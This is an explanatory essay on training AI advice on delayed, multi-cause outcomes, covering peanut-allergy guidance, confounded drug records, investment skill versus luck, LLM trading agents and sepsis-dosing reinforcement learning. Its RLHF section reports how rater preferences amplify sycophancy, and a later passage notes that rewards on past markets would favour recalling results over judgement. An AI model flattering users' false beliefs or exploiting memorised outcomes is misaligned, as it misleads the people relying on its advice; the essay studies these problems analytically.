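# Training AI advice on results that arrive late and have many causes

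## What it means to train advice on its results

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage will continue. People now ask language models whether to take a drug, change jobs, buy a fund or support a policy. Developers shape the answers with a *training signal*, the information used in training to judge which of the model's outputs were better. For advice, that signal has mostly come from what people wrote or how they rated the model's answers. Developers could instead take it from the *outcome*, the result that the person wanted the advice to improve, such as survival, earnings or wealth. They already train on results in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test suite can check an answer almost at once. No such checker exists for questions like whether a baby should eat peanuts, on which official advice was wrong for about a decade.

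### Learning from text

In 1998 the UK Department of Health advised that infants with a family history of allergic disease should avoid peanuts until age three, according to the review *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommended the same delay in 2000. *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware* attributes the advice to a concern that early exposure might trigger the allergy.

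Training a language model on text means having it guess the next word of an existing passage and adjusting it when the guess is off. A model trained this way on everything that doctors, health agencies and parents had written by 2005 would have scored well by advising avoidance, because the passages did, whether or not avoidance prevented allergy.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gave an early demonstration of the general problem. It contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The explanation that models also learn the mistakes in human text as they get better at imitating it still makes sense, although those models are long obsolete.

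Imitation can also remove mistakes that experts make independently. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of facts, gave each simulated expert a partly false version of it, and trained a small model on text the experts generated. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Because the experts' errors were independent, they were scattered over many wrong answers, and the right answer became the most probable one. If all the experts had made the same mistake, that mistake would have been the most probable answer. Imitation can also correct errors when specialists write more about what they know, because the better-informed text then dominates on each topic. That would not have corrected the guidance on peanuts either, because specialists had written it.

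Correcting an error in print may not correct a model's advice. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. Eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 gave the superseded verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) would give the old one about a third of the time, so these rates are less bad than they sound. It is more worrying that older reviews appeared more often than newer ones in the one training corpus the team could search. However, *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models recall current guidelines far better than earlier versions, with accuracy on the old versions only 25% to 54% of their accuracy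 on the new.

So models probably follow the literature when it corrects itself, though with some delay. The remaining problem is errors that nobody has corrected yet, and medicine has had many. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) counted 396 medical reversals, which are established practices that a later trial contradicted.

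### Learning from ratings

After the text stage, developers usually apply *reinforcement learning*: the system tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earned more reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) the reward comes from people's ratings or comparisons of outputs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. Raters see two answers, A and B, and pick one. From many such choices a second model learns a score r for each answer, commonly by fitting

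P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The procedure then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for changing it too much. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a model trained on text from 2005 recommends avoiding peanuts 80% of the time and feeding them early 20% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose 80% of the raters also prefer the avoidance answer. The fitted score gap is then ln 4, or about 1.39, and with β = 1 the training multiplies the odds by another 4. The model now recommends avoidance at odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. With β = 2, it does so 98.5% of the time. The raters shared the error in the text, so training on their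 preferences made the model's error worse.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem covers any behaviour that is over-represented among highly scored answers. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted in the direction the rewards favoured in every configuration. According to their formula, a model that is already nearly certain hardly changes, which limits the damage bad raters can do to a correct belief but also makes it hard for good raters to correct a wrong one.

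*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that better raters would not fix this problem, because they would still judge advice before anyone has followed it. Silver and Sutton call such a rating a prejudgement, and a model trained on prejudgements cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. For example, a conscientious paediatrician in 2000 would have marked down the advice to feed babies peanuts early. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals that come from the world after the action.

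### What the outcome would have added

For peanuts, a signal eventually came from a *randomised trial*, which assigns the advice or treatment by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in what they were assigned. *Randomized trial of peanut consumption in infants at risk for peanut allergy* (2015) reports the LEAP trial, whose investigators assigned 640 infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until age five. At that age, 17.2% of the avoiders and 3.2% of the eaters had peanut allergy, according to Fleischer, Sicherer and colleagues (2015) in *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*.

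If each child scores 1 for no allergy at age five and 0 for an allergy, "feed early" averages 0.968 and "avoid" averages 0.828. Training on those scores would have moved a model towards early feeding, whatever doctors, parents and raters believed. The considerable appeal of outcomes as a training signal comes entirely from this independence from people's beliefs.

But for every child behind those two numbers, the *feedback lag*, the time between giving advice and observing its outcome, was more than four years. LEAP also produced only 640 grades, whereas AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main example, generated a hundred million formal proofs and had a checker to grade them.

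Each grade was also weak evidence about the advice. Most of the children who avoided peanut had no peanut allergy at five. According to Fleischer and colleagues, about seven infants had to eat peanut to prevent one allergy, so we learn very little about the advice from one healthy five-year-old who ate it. Her eczema, the other food she ate and whether her parents followed the trial's instructions also affected the result. Working out how much one decision or piece of advice contributed to an outcome with many causes is called *credit assignment*.

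The obvious response to a long lag is to use a *proxy*, an early measure that stands in for the outcome. Ratings by users or experts are proxies. So are resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, which make up most of the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose for a health assistant. Instruments measure these, which is an improvement on opinion, but nobody wants a low resting heart rate for its own sake. Someone has to decide that it indicates health, and that decision can rest on the same shared beliefs that outcome training was meant to correct. Proxies can also disagree. In LEAP, blood tests for peanut antibodies classed considerably more infants as sensitised than skin tests did, so rewards based on the two tests would have differed.

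### Two outcomes, one of them always missing

The remaining difficulty, which would persist even if results arrived overnight, is that we can't observe a person's *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened to the same person under different advice. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment or advice, and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it. Let Y be 1 if a child has an allergy at five and 0 if she doesn't. The effect of early peanut on a child is Y(1) − Y(0), so a child whom it would save from the allergy has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. No one can compute this effect for any child, because she either ate peanut as an infant or didn't, and we see only the outcome of what she did. If she ate peanut and is well, we know that Y(1) = 0, but we don't know whether the peanut protected her or she was never going to be allergic.

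What researchers can estimate is an average over a group. In LEAP it was 3.2% minus 17.2%, a fall of 14 percentage points.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies the same notation to model training. Y(x) is a reader's response if given text x, and the aim is to maximise the average response if *everyone* received x. A data set of texts and responses instead gives the average among the people who read x. Readers who like hateful content, for instance, both seek it out and rate it highly, so a model trained on their ratings learns that hateful text gets high ratings. This is an example of *confounding*, where something that influenced the choice also influenced the outcome.

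### A drug that helps everyone and looks harmful

Confounding can reverse a comparison as well as blur it. In an invented example, half of 2,000 patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 240 (30%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
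| Mild | 200 | 8 (4%) | 800 | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 248 (24.8%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

The drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% among severely ill patients and from 5% to 4% among mildly ill ones. But in the bottom row, which combines both groups, treated patients die at twice the rate of untreated patients. This is because 80% of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 20% of the untreated, so the bottom row mostly compares severely ill patients with mildly ill ones.

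A model could be trained on these records without the severity column, with a reward of 1 for each patient who survived and 0 for each who died. The average reward is 0.752 for "give the drug" and 0.88 for "withhold it", so training pushes the model to advise withholding the drug. If doctors followed that advice for all 2,000 patients, 450 would die (400 severe, 50 mild). Under the doctors' original practice 368 died, and giving everyone the drug would have reduced that to 340. The model learned from true outcomes, with no human opinion in the reward, yet its advice is worse than that of the doctors whose records it learned from. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because two million patients in the same proportions would give the same averages, only with more confidence in them.

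If the records show severity, it is easy to correct for it by comparing treated and untreated patients within each severity group, and patients who got the drug do better in both groups. But doctors also act on things they never write down, which is why it is so hard to learn correctly from patient records.

Random assignment removes the error even if nobody knows what the confounder is. If a coin toss decides whether each of the 2,000 patients gets the drug, each arm has about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. Among the treated, 150 severe and 20 mild patients die, or 17%. Among the untreated, 200 severe and 25 mild patients die, or 22.5%. The death rate is 5.5 points lower with the drug, which is the average of the true effects, 10 points for severe cases and 1 point for mild ones. A model rewarded on these records learns to give the drug.

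The peanut evidence went through the same two stages. *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention* notes that, before the trial, peanut allergy was found to be ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as in Israel, where infants ate peanut early. But the two countries differ in many other ways. Comparing families within Britain would have been no more reliable, because the official advice to avoid peanut was aimed at infants with a family history of allergy. Families who followed it would have had more allergic children even if peanut made no difference. Random assignment in LEAP settled the question for high-risk infants, but not for low-risk infants, whom the trial did not enrol.

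The logs of AI systems have this problem too. A programmer with a difficult code base may pick a different assistant from one with an easy job, and the difficulty also affects whether the code works. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, prove that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with replays of each model on stored prompts, is enough to estimate how well each model would do. Adding the large confounded log can reduce the noise in the estimate, but the log can't make the comparison valid. Researchers studying AI advice have an advantage over those studying drugs, because they can replay a prompt to see what another model would have said, though not what would have happened to the person next. The proof also assumes a single exchange with no memory of the user, while advice about an illness or a career tends to take many exchanges.

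Eight cases show these difficulties, mostly one at a time. Investment advice illustrates credit assignment, because luck is so large a part of any return. Sepsis treatment illustrates confounding in hospital records. With heart-rhythm drugs, a proxy improved while deaths rose. Job training in California illustrates feedback lag and raises the question of whether eighteen months of results can stand in for nine years. The case of the AI consultant in Kenyan clinics compares one proxy, expert ratings, with patient outcomes. Career and personal advice illustrates the missing counterfactual outcome, which following people up does not supply. Ratings given before and after the result is known test whether hindsight makes a rating a better proxy. Forecasting models avoid most of the feedback lag by training on events that have already resolved.

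## Investment advice: telling skill from luck

Suppose an adviser tells a client to buy shares in one company, and she buys them instead of a fund that holds the whole market. A year later she can look up both returns. The fund's price is public whether or not she bought it, and a purchase of a few thousand dollars hardly moves any price. So she can nearly see the counterfactual outcome, which nobody could see for any child in the peanut trial. Confounding mostly goes away too, because she is comparing two investments over the same dates rather than two groups of clients. Noise and feedback lag remain, and they hide most of what an adviser's skill contributes.

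### How long a record has to be

Investors judge a return against a *benchmark*, usually an index fund that holds the whole market. The *excess return* is the adviser's return minus the benchmark's. The *information ratio* (IR) is the average yearly excess return divided by its standard deviation, which measures how much the excess return varies from year to year.

Write μ for the average yearly excess return and σ for its standard deviation, so that IR = μ/σ. Good and bad luck partly cancel over a longer record. As Cochrane, an economist, explains in his notes on mutual funds, luck alone spreads average returns over T years by only σ/√T. The t-statistic divides the average by that spread:

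t = μ / (σ/√T) = IR × √T

Researchers usually want a t of about 2, because luck alone produces a result that far from zero only about one time in twenty. The record must therefore cover (2/IR)² years. An adviser who beats the benchmark by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an IR of 0.5 and needs 16 years. With an IR of 0.3, the adviser would need about 44 years, which is longer than most careers.

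Even after 16 years, about half of all advisers with that much skill would still fall short, because the *expected* t has only just reached 2. An adviser with that skill would need a record of about 32 years to have an 80% chance of passing.

Training can still work without proof of each adviser's skill, as long as better advice earns more reward on average, which it does here. But a single grade is often wrong. If returns follow a bell curve, the adviser with an IR of 0.5 beats the benchmark in 69% of years, and one without skill does so in 50%. If the two are compared over one year, with equal and independent swings, the unskilled adviser comes out ahead 36% of the time. Training therefore needs a great many of these grades, because each carries so little information, but they don't push it in the wrong direction as the confounded drug records do.

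### Lucky advisers

Training an AI on the recommendations of the advisers with the best records can mean training it on advisers who were only lucky. If 1,000 advisers have no skill and an even chance of beating the benchmark each year, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating it ten years in a row, so about one of them will have a perfect ten-year record.

Now suppose that ten of the thousand have skill, with an IR of 0.5. Each of them has a 2.5% chance of winning ten years running, so on average the skilled advisers produce 0.25 perfect records and the 990 others produce 0.97. If a developer trained a model on the advice of those with perfect records, about four in five of them would have been lucky rather than skilled.

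### More recommendations, if they are independent

An adviser who makes many recommendations a year gives us more to grade. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* sets out the usual rule, which Grinold proposed in 1989, that expected IR equals the *information coefficient* times the square root of breadth. The coefficient is the correlation between an adviser's forecasts and the returns that follow, and breadth is the number of independent forecasts in a year.

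Suppose the coefficient is 0.05, a very weak relation. An adviser who makes 100 independent forecasts a year then has an IR of 0.5 and needs 16 years to reach t = 2, as before. An adviser who makes 1,600 independent forecasts a year has an IR of 2 and needs one year. Both need 1,600 forecasts in total.

But forecasts are often correlated. An adviser who recommends fifty technology companies, for example, has mostly made one bet on technology. If every pair of recommendations has a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred recommendations are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above ten.

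This matters a lot for a language model with many customers, since it may give them all similar advice on the same day. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) records how 3,505 user-funded accounts, all run by the same model, traded twelve joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Those purchases are not 1,544 independent tests of the model's judgement. They also cast doubt on the assumption this section began with, because thousands of clients acting on the same advice at once can move the price.

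### What decades of fund records show

Professional fund managers have left exactly the kind of record that outcome training would use. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, examined 3,156 actively managed US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. For each fund they estimated *alpha*, the average return left over after accounting for the fund's exposure to some well-known sources of return:

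fund − bills = α + b(market − bills) + s(small − large) + h(value − growth) + error

Here "bills" is the return on US Treasury bills, which are nearly riskless. The term "small − large" is the return on shares of small companies minus the return on shares of large ones. The term "value − growth" is the return on shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus the return on expensive ones.

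Fama and French then simulated a world in which no fund had any alpha. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and estimated all the alphas again. They did the draw and the estimation 10,000 times. Each draw used the same months for every fund, which preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.

After costs, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but the simulated fund at that rank did better in about 90% of the simulations. Real funds matched the simulated ones only in about the top 3%, and even there Fama and French could not tell the good funds from the lucky bad ones. The top group's overall estimated alpha was close to zero.

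Two of their figures show that a fund's record is weak evidence of skill. They put the standard deviation of true alpha, before expenses, at about 1.25% a year, while the average standard error of a single fund's alpha was 3.4% a year. If both skill and error follow bell curves, the best guess for a fund that beat its benchmark by 3.4% a year is a true alpha of about 0.4%, with luck accounting for nearly nine-tenths of the apparent success.

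Later work disputes how rare skill is. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) tested the method on simulated data in which the good funds were known, and found that it often missed them. The simulated draws sometimes included very few months for funds with short histories, which produced extreme results that made real success look ordinary. An earlier method, by Kosowski and colleagues (2006), had the opposite fault and found skill where none existed. After Harvey and Liu repaired the method, the evidence for outperformance fell somewhere between what the two methods had found. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, and that skilled funds were fairly common before 1996 but had almost disappeared by 2006.

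*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* makes a more basic objection, that alpha is the wrong measure of skill. It reports differences in skill that last as long as ten years but appear mainly in the size of funds, because investors move their money to better managers. If a large fund is harder to run well, a skilled manager may end up with an ordinary return per dollar. Fama and French had roughly 350,000 monthly returns, yet economists still disagree about how many managers are skilled.

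### A model that has read the ending

Investors have long used old prices to test strategies without waiting decades for new results. In such a test, called a *backtest*, they replay past markets and record what the strategy would have earned. Backtests of a language model have a serious flaw, because its training data may include what happened in those markets. This is *look-ahead leakage*, the use of information that nobody had at the time of the decision.

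*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares rose about 318% in a day after news of a government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. A model that gets the original headline and predicts a rise may be reasoning about the loan, or it may be recalling the jump from its training data. Hiding the company's name removes only some of the clues.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested how much a model can recall by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without supplying any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time. The rank correlation between the model's guesses and the real moves was 0.69, but it fell to 0.25 for moves after the model's training data ended, with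 a margin of error that included zero.

Whether such memories inflate a backtest seems to depend on the set-up. Wang's trading agents picked shares no better when they could see the real names. But *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested a method that weakens the influence of memorised outcomes on a model's answers. For one of the five small models tested, the method cut the average return on past data by 67.1%. For the three larger ones, it hardly changed results on data from 2025, after their training. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites another study, FINSABER, which found that much of the apparent alpha of language models vanished after correcting for look-ahead and for *survivorship bias*, the error of testing only on companies that lasted.

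Leakage can also come from the test data. Companies often announce their results just after the market closes at 4 p.m. If a backtest matches news to prices by date alone, the strategy can buy at the 4 p.m. price using news from 4:05. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings headlines and sold after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.067% when the test used each headline's actual time and traded at the next morning's opening price.

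Leakage does more harm in outcome training than in testing, where it inflates scores. Reinforcement learning on old markets would reward a model for recalling what happened, which doesn't help a client who is investing now. Developers who train models on prediction-market questions face the same risk. A live test avoids leakage because the results don't exist yet, but developers again have to wait a long time for them.

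### Language models as investors

The early live tests were short. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) let models trade for 50 days as real prices and news arrived. *StockBench* (2025) replayed several months of trading from after the models' training data ended, and compared the models' results with those of a portfolio split equally among the same shares.

Public contests have been shorter still. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, a start-up's contest called Alpha Arena gave eight leading models $10,000 each in four two-week rounds. The article also cites a blogger's count of 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. The winners get the headlines, but as with the thousand advisers, somebody will win if there are enough entrants.

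*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive gain, on a simulated account with a broker. Wang's test is broader, with 91 runs of six models from four companies in three markets. The models chose among 56 large US companies. Names and dates were hidden in about half of the runs, and the table gives the results of those runs.

| Test | Period | Assets | Comparison | Result |
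|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | January to November 2026 | 56 US shares | US market fund, +12.1% | Model averages from −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Wang | 2022 | Same | Same fund, −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% |
| Wang | 2020 | Same | Same fund, +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 11 March to 28 August 2026 | Shares, simulated money | US market fund, +14.4% | +34.5%, with a deeper fall along the way |
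| Alpha Arena (Business Standard) | Four rounds of two weeks | US technology shares | Profit or loss | 6 of 32 results in profit, about a third of the money lost |
| Barton and colleagues | Four days to 15 August 2026 | Cryptocurrency contracts, mostly simulated money | Human traders, 50% of trades won | 41% of trades won |

The 34.5% is weaker evidence than it looks. The account ran on fixed rules, which Jia and colleagues call deterministic fallbacks, so it doesn't cleanly test the language models' judgement. The record also covers less than six months. For a 20-point lead to reach t = 2 in that time, the excess return would need a standard deviation below about 15% a year, and a portfolio that chases recent winners can easily be more volatile than that. Chasing winners was profitable in 2026 anyway. A mechanical trend-following rule in Wang's test made 19.0%, more than any of the models.

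Wang used a regression much like Fama and French's to separate alpha from exposure to the market and to investment styles. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year. In 2022 the models lost less than the market because they held a lot of cash, not because they chose better shares. But the typical standard error of one run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so detecting a real edge of 2% a year would have taken about 52 years of results. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average. None of the six models was its company's most powerful, so stronger ones may do better.

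The more informative test graded single decisions, which come much faster than yearly returns. Wang scored each purchase by how far the share beat the market over the next five days, and each sale by how far the share fell behind it. Over 9,101 decisions the average score was −0.10%, and the margin of error included zero. The shares the models bought went on to beat the market by 0.18%, but those they sold beat it by 0.32%. The decisions were about as good as picking a random company from the same industry. All five models that traded actively preferred shares with good news, yet the news score had almost no relation to the next week's return (a rank correlation of 0.004). In 2020 the models had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

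Selling in a panic and buying on good news are common human habits, and the models may well have learned them from text. Grades based on real prices could fairly quickly correct the habit of buying on good news, because five-day results are plentiful. A habit that only costs money in a crash would take much longer to correct, because crashes are rare.

### Choosing what to reward

Even a perfectly measured return can't serve as a training signal until someone picks a benchmark. In Wang's 2020 test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, made 25.4%, which was 8 points more than the market fund and 15 points less than an equal split among the 56 companies. The equal split's return was inflated because the list contains companies that are large today. Fama and French's results also depended on the benchmark. When they added a fourth factor, for the tendency of recent winners to keep winning,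 their estimate of alpha for the top 3% of funds turned negative. *CLQT* (2026), another test for trading models, reports results against eight benchmarks. That is sensible for evaluation, but training needs a single number to reward, so someone still has to choose one benchmark or combine them.

Cochrane and Moskowitz point out in *Luck versus Skill* that a fund can also raise its returns without skill by taking more risk, either by borrowing or by buying shares that swing more than the market. A model rewarded for raw returns while prices are rising would learn to tell people to borrow to invest.

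Subtracting a penalty for swings helps, but some risks don't show up in returns for years. A strategy might beat its benchmark by 3% in 19 years out of 20 and trail it by 60% in the other. On average it would trail the benchmark slightly, yet 60% of ten-year records would show a steady 3% gain over it with no swings, and the information ratio would look superb. Estimating the risk of rare outcomes takes very large samples, in medicine as well as in finance.

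The right reward also depends on the client's aims. Suppose an investment has an equal chance each year of gaining 50% or losing 40%. Its average gain is 5% a year, so a reward based on clients' average wealth would encourage the AI to recommend it. But one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90, and most people who hold the investment for long enough will lose money while a few become very rich. A reward based on the typical client's wealth would therefore discourage the same advice. Both rewards are consistent with the same facts about the market, so more price data would not show which one to use.

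A client who needs a house deposit in two years may reasonably turn down a higher expected return. Models seem able to act on that preference once someone states it. When Wang added a rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of the model's money in stocks fell by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9.4 points.

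## Sepsis treatment: learning from hospital records

A hospital can't look up how a patient would have done on a different dose, the way an investor can look up the return on a fund she didn't buy. It does have records of thousands of patients who were given different doses, including whether they survived. Feedback also comes fairly quickly, since researchers often count deaths within 90 days. But doctors had reasons for choosing those doses, and a patient may get a dozen or more doses before anyone learns whether she lives.

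Sepsis is an infection severe enough to damage the body's organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluid and *vasopressors*, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that too much fluid can lead to fluid in the lungs and respiratory failure, and that studies have linked high doses of vasopressors to heart problems and more deaths. Guidelines leave many decisions to doctors, who vary widely in how much fluid and vasopressor they give. A learning system needs that variation because it can only compare doses that doctors gave.

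### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues tried to learn better doses from such records in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Their system is old and isn't a language model, but later researchers mostly kept its set-up. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 studies of this kind, and 11 of them, including the original, divide time into four-hour blocks.

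The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. For each patient, Komorowski and colleagues extracted 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and the treatment given, over up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. They divided this period into four-hour blocks, giving each patient at most 18. A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a *state* that a patient could be in.

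In each block, the system could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, and was 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not. The aim was to find the *policy* (a rule that picks an action for every state) with the highest expected reward.

Critics asked why the AI Clinician wasn't also rewarded for keeping blood pressure up. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that some treatments in earlier studies had improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but led to worse survival. They added that experienced doctors often remind juniors that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best strategy. The AI Clinician therefore used no proxy rewards, so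 it had only one reward per patient from which to judge up to 18 doses.

### Passing the outcome back to earlier doses

A patient who dies after 18 doses may have had 17 good ones. This is credit assignment again, with the added complication that each dose changes the condition in which the patient gets the next. The AI Clinician never works out which dose saved or killed a particular patient. It pools everyone who passed through the same state and looks at where they went next. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, set out the equation behind this, which in simplified form is:

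Q(s, a) = r + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of giving dose a in state s. The immediate reward r is zero until the end of the history. P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients given that dose in that state who were in state s′ four hours later, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The discount γ is usually slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

Here is an example with invented numbers and γ = 1. If 90% of stable patients survive, being stable is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points. If 40% of worsening patients survive, worsening is worth −20. Among patients with low blood pressure who got a small dose of vasopressor, 70% were stable four hours later and 30% were worsening, so the dose is worth 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20 = 50. Among those who got none, half were stable and half were worsening, so giving none is worth 30.

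The small dose therefore gets 20 points more credit, although none of these patients had yet recovered or died. If the policy picks the small dose, 50 becomes the value of low blood pressure, and training uses it to judge the doses that patients got four hours earlier. In this way the final outcome affects the value of every earlier dose, back to the first block. The AI Clinician used *policy iteration*, which calculates the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to its best dose, and repeats until nothing changes.

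All of this depends on the state containing everything that matters for what happens next. If "low blood pressure" covers both patients in shock and patients who are otherwise fairly well, and doctors treat the two groups differently, then differences in outcomes between doses partly reflect how sick the patients already were.

The grouping also has a worrying amount of influence on the learned policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted sepsis records into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, the agreement was 14%. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who built the AI Clinician, also co-wrote this paper. For the AI Clinician, they made 500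 models from different groupings and kept the one that scored best, so the result depends heavily on how they scored the models.

### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The obvious way to score a policy is to treat patients with it, but a bad policy would kill some of them. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating how well one policy would have done from records made under another. The usual method, *importance sampling*, finds patients who happened to get the doses that the new policy would have given, and counts them more heavily to make up for those who didn't. A patient with T blocks gets the weight

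w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_doc(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_doc(a_T | s_T)]

where π_new is the probability that the new policy picks the dose that the patient really got, and π_doc is the probability that doctors picked it for patients in that state. The AI Clinician's evaluation used the weighted version, in which a policy's score is Σ(w × R) / Σw, with R as each patient's final reward.

If the new policy always recommends one dose per state, π_new is 1 for that dose and 0 for any other. Suppose a patient had two blocks, and doctors gave her first dose to half the patients in the same state as her, and her second dose to a quarter. If the policy recommends both doses, her weight is 2 × 4 = 8, so her outcome counts eight times. If it recommends a different dose in either block, her weight is zero and her outcome isn't counted.

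With 18 blocks, nearly all patients fail to match the policy throughout. If the policy picks the doctors' dose 80% of the time, independently in each block, then 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8%, of full-length histories match, which would be about 308 of the 17,083 patients. If it picks the doctors' dose half the time, the expected number of matching patients is 0.07. Shorter blocks make this worse. With 72 hourly blocks, the policy would have to agree with doctors on 94.6% of decisions to keep the same 308 patients. Yet the condition of patients in intensive care can change a lot in four hours, and Sun and Tang got their best overall estimates from policies trained on one-hour and two-hour blocks.

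Real records have the same problem. In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, only 25 of 3,855 patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for 3.7 blocks on average, compared with 13 for patients in general, so the score came almost entirely from unusually short stays. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common dose left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

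The patients who remain can also have very unequal weights. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², measures how many equally weighted patients would provide the same information. If one patient has a weight of 90 and ten others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2.

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*. Their model recommended a dose of dexmedetomidine, a sedative, every six hours for patients in intensive care. The effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions in the main data and 8.00 out of 274 at a hospital in another country. They used a second method, *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns to predict the eventual reward for each state and dose, so it can produce an estimate even where no doctor gave the recommended dose.

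| Records | Method | Model's score | Doctors' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,531 admissions | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 |
| 2,531 admissions | Importance sampling | −0.475 | 0.283 |
| 274 admissions | Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.186 | −0.436 |
| 274 admissions | Importance sampling | 0.923 | −0.251 |

On the main data, the two methods rank the model and the doctors differently. The importance-sampling estimate for the model ranges from −3.197 to 1.222, so it rules out very little. The abstract reports only the fitted Q-evaluation scores, though it says the model needs further evaluation.

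### Scores that are too good

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions to intensive-care units in other hospitals. Its median score was 84.5, and the doctors' was 56.9. Survival scores 100 and death scores −100, so a score of 84.5 implies a death rate below 8%, and discounting would lower that rate further. In those hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. For the AI Clinician's score to be accurate, better dosing of two familiar treatments would have to halve deaths from sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues report that every new sepsis treatment of the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

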